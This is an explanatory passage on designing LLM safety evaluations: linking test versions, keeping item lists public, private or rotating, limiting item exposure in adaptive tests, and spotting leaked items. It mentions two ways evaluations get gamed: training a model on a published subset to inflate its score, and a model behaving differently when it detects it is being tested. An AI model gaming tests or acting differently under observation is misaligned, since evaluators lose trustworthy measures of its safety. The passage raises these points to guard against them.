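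Evaluators can put two versions of a test on the same scale by running the same models on both, even if the versions share no items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models can answer every item in a benchmark, which human test-takers rarely do. Open models are best for linking versions because an evaluator can keep a copy and run it again years later. If the judge changes, the evaluator must regrade the old responses with the new judge.

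### Published, private and rotating lists

A short published list is easy to train on, which can make its scores misleading. Suppose a model fails 80 of HarmBench's 400 items, including 12 of the 25 in a published subset. If its developer trains it to refuse just those 25, its safety rate rises from 52% to 100% on the subset but only from 80% to 83% on the full benchmark. This can happen unintentionally if the list ends up in the training data. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a short list that many people reuse is easier to recognize.

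Keeping the list private helps only if nobody can reconstruct it. If an evaluator ranks a public pool by entropy using a public response matrix, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same items. A private random draw can't be reproduced this way. Testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer's servers, so even a private list becomes less secret with use. Outsiders also can't check a score based on prompts they haven't seen.

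Rotating the subset limits how long any one list of items matters. AIR-Bench has enough items for 227 separate random tests of 25, while SimpleSafetyTests has enough for only four. Carefully chosen subsets run out sooner because each new version can't reuse the best items from earlier ones. Rotation therefore suits random or stratified samples from a large pool, or a benchmark with a steady supply of new items.

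Adaptive tests can give many models the same few items. If every test starts from the same ability estimate and always picks the most informative item, every model gets the same first item. The second is one of at most two, depending on the first response, and the third is one of at most four. The first five items for all models therefore come from a set of at most 31. Choosing at random among, for example, the ten most informative items at each step spreads exposure over more items and loses little precision when the pool has many good items.

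Combining these approaches is more practical than relying on any one of them. An evaluator can publish a fixed subset for quick experiments, as Beyer and colleagues propose, and keep a second set of similar items private for important comparisons. If a model does much better on the published items than on the private ones, while older models do about equally well on both, the published items have probably leaked into training data and need replacing.
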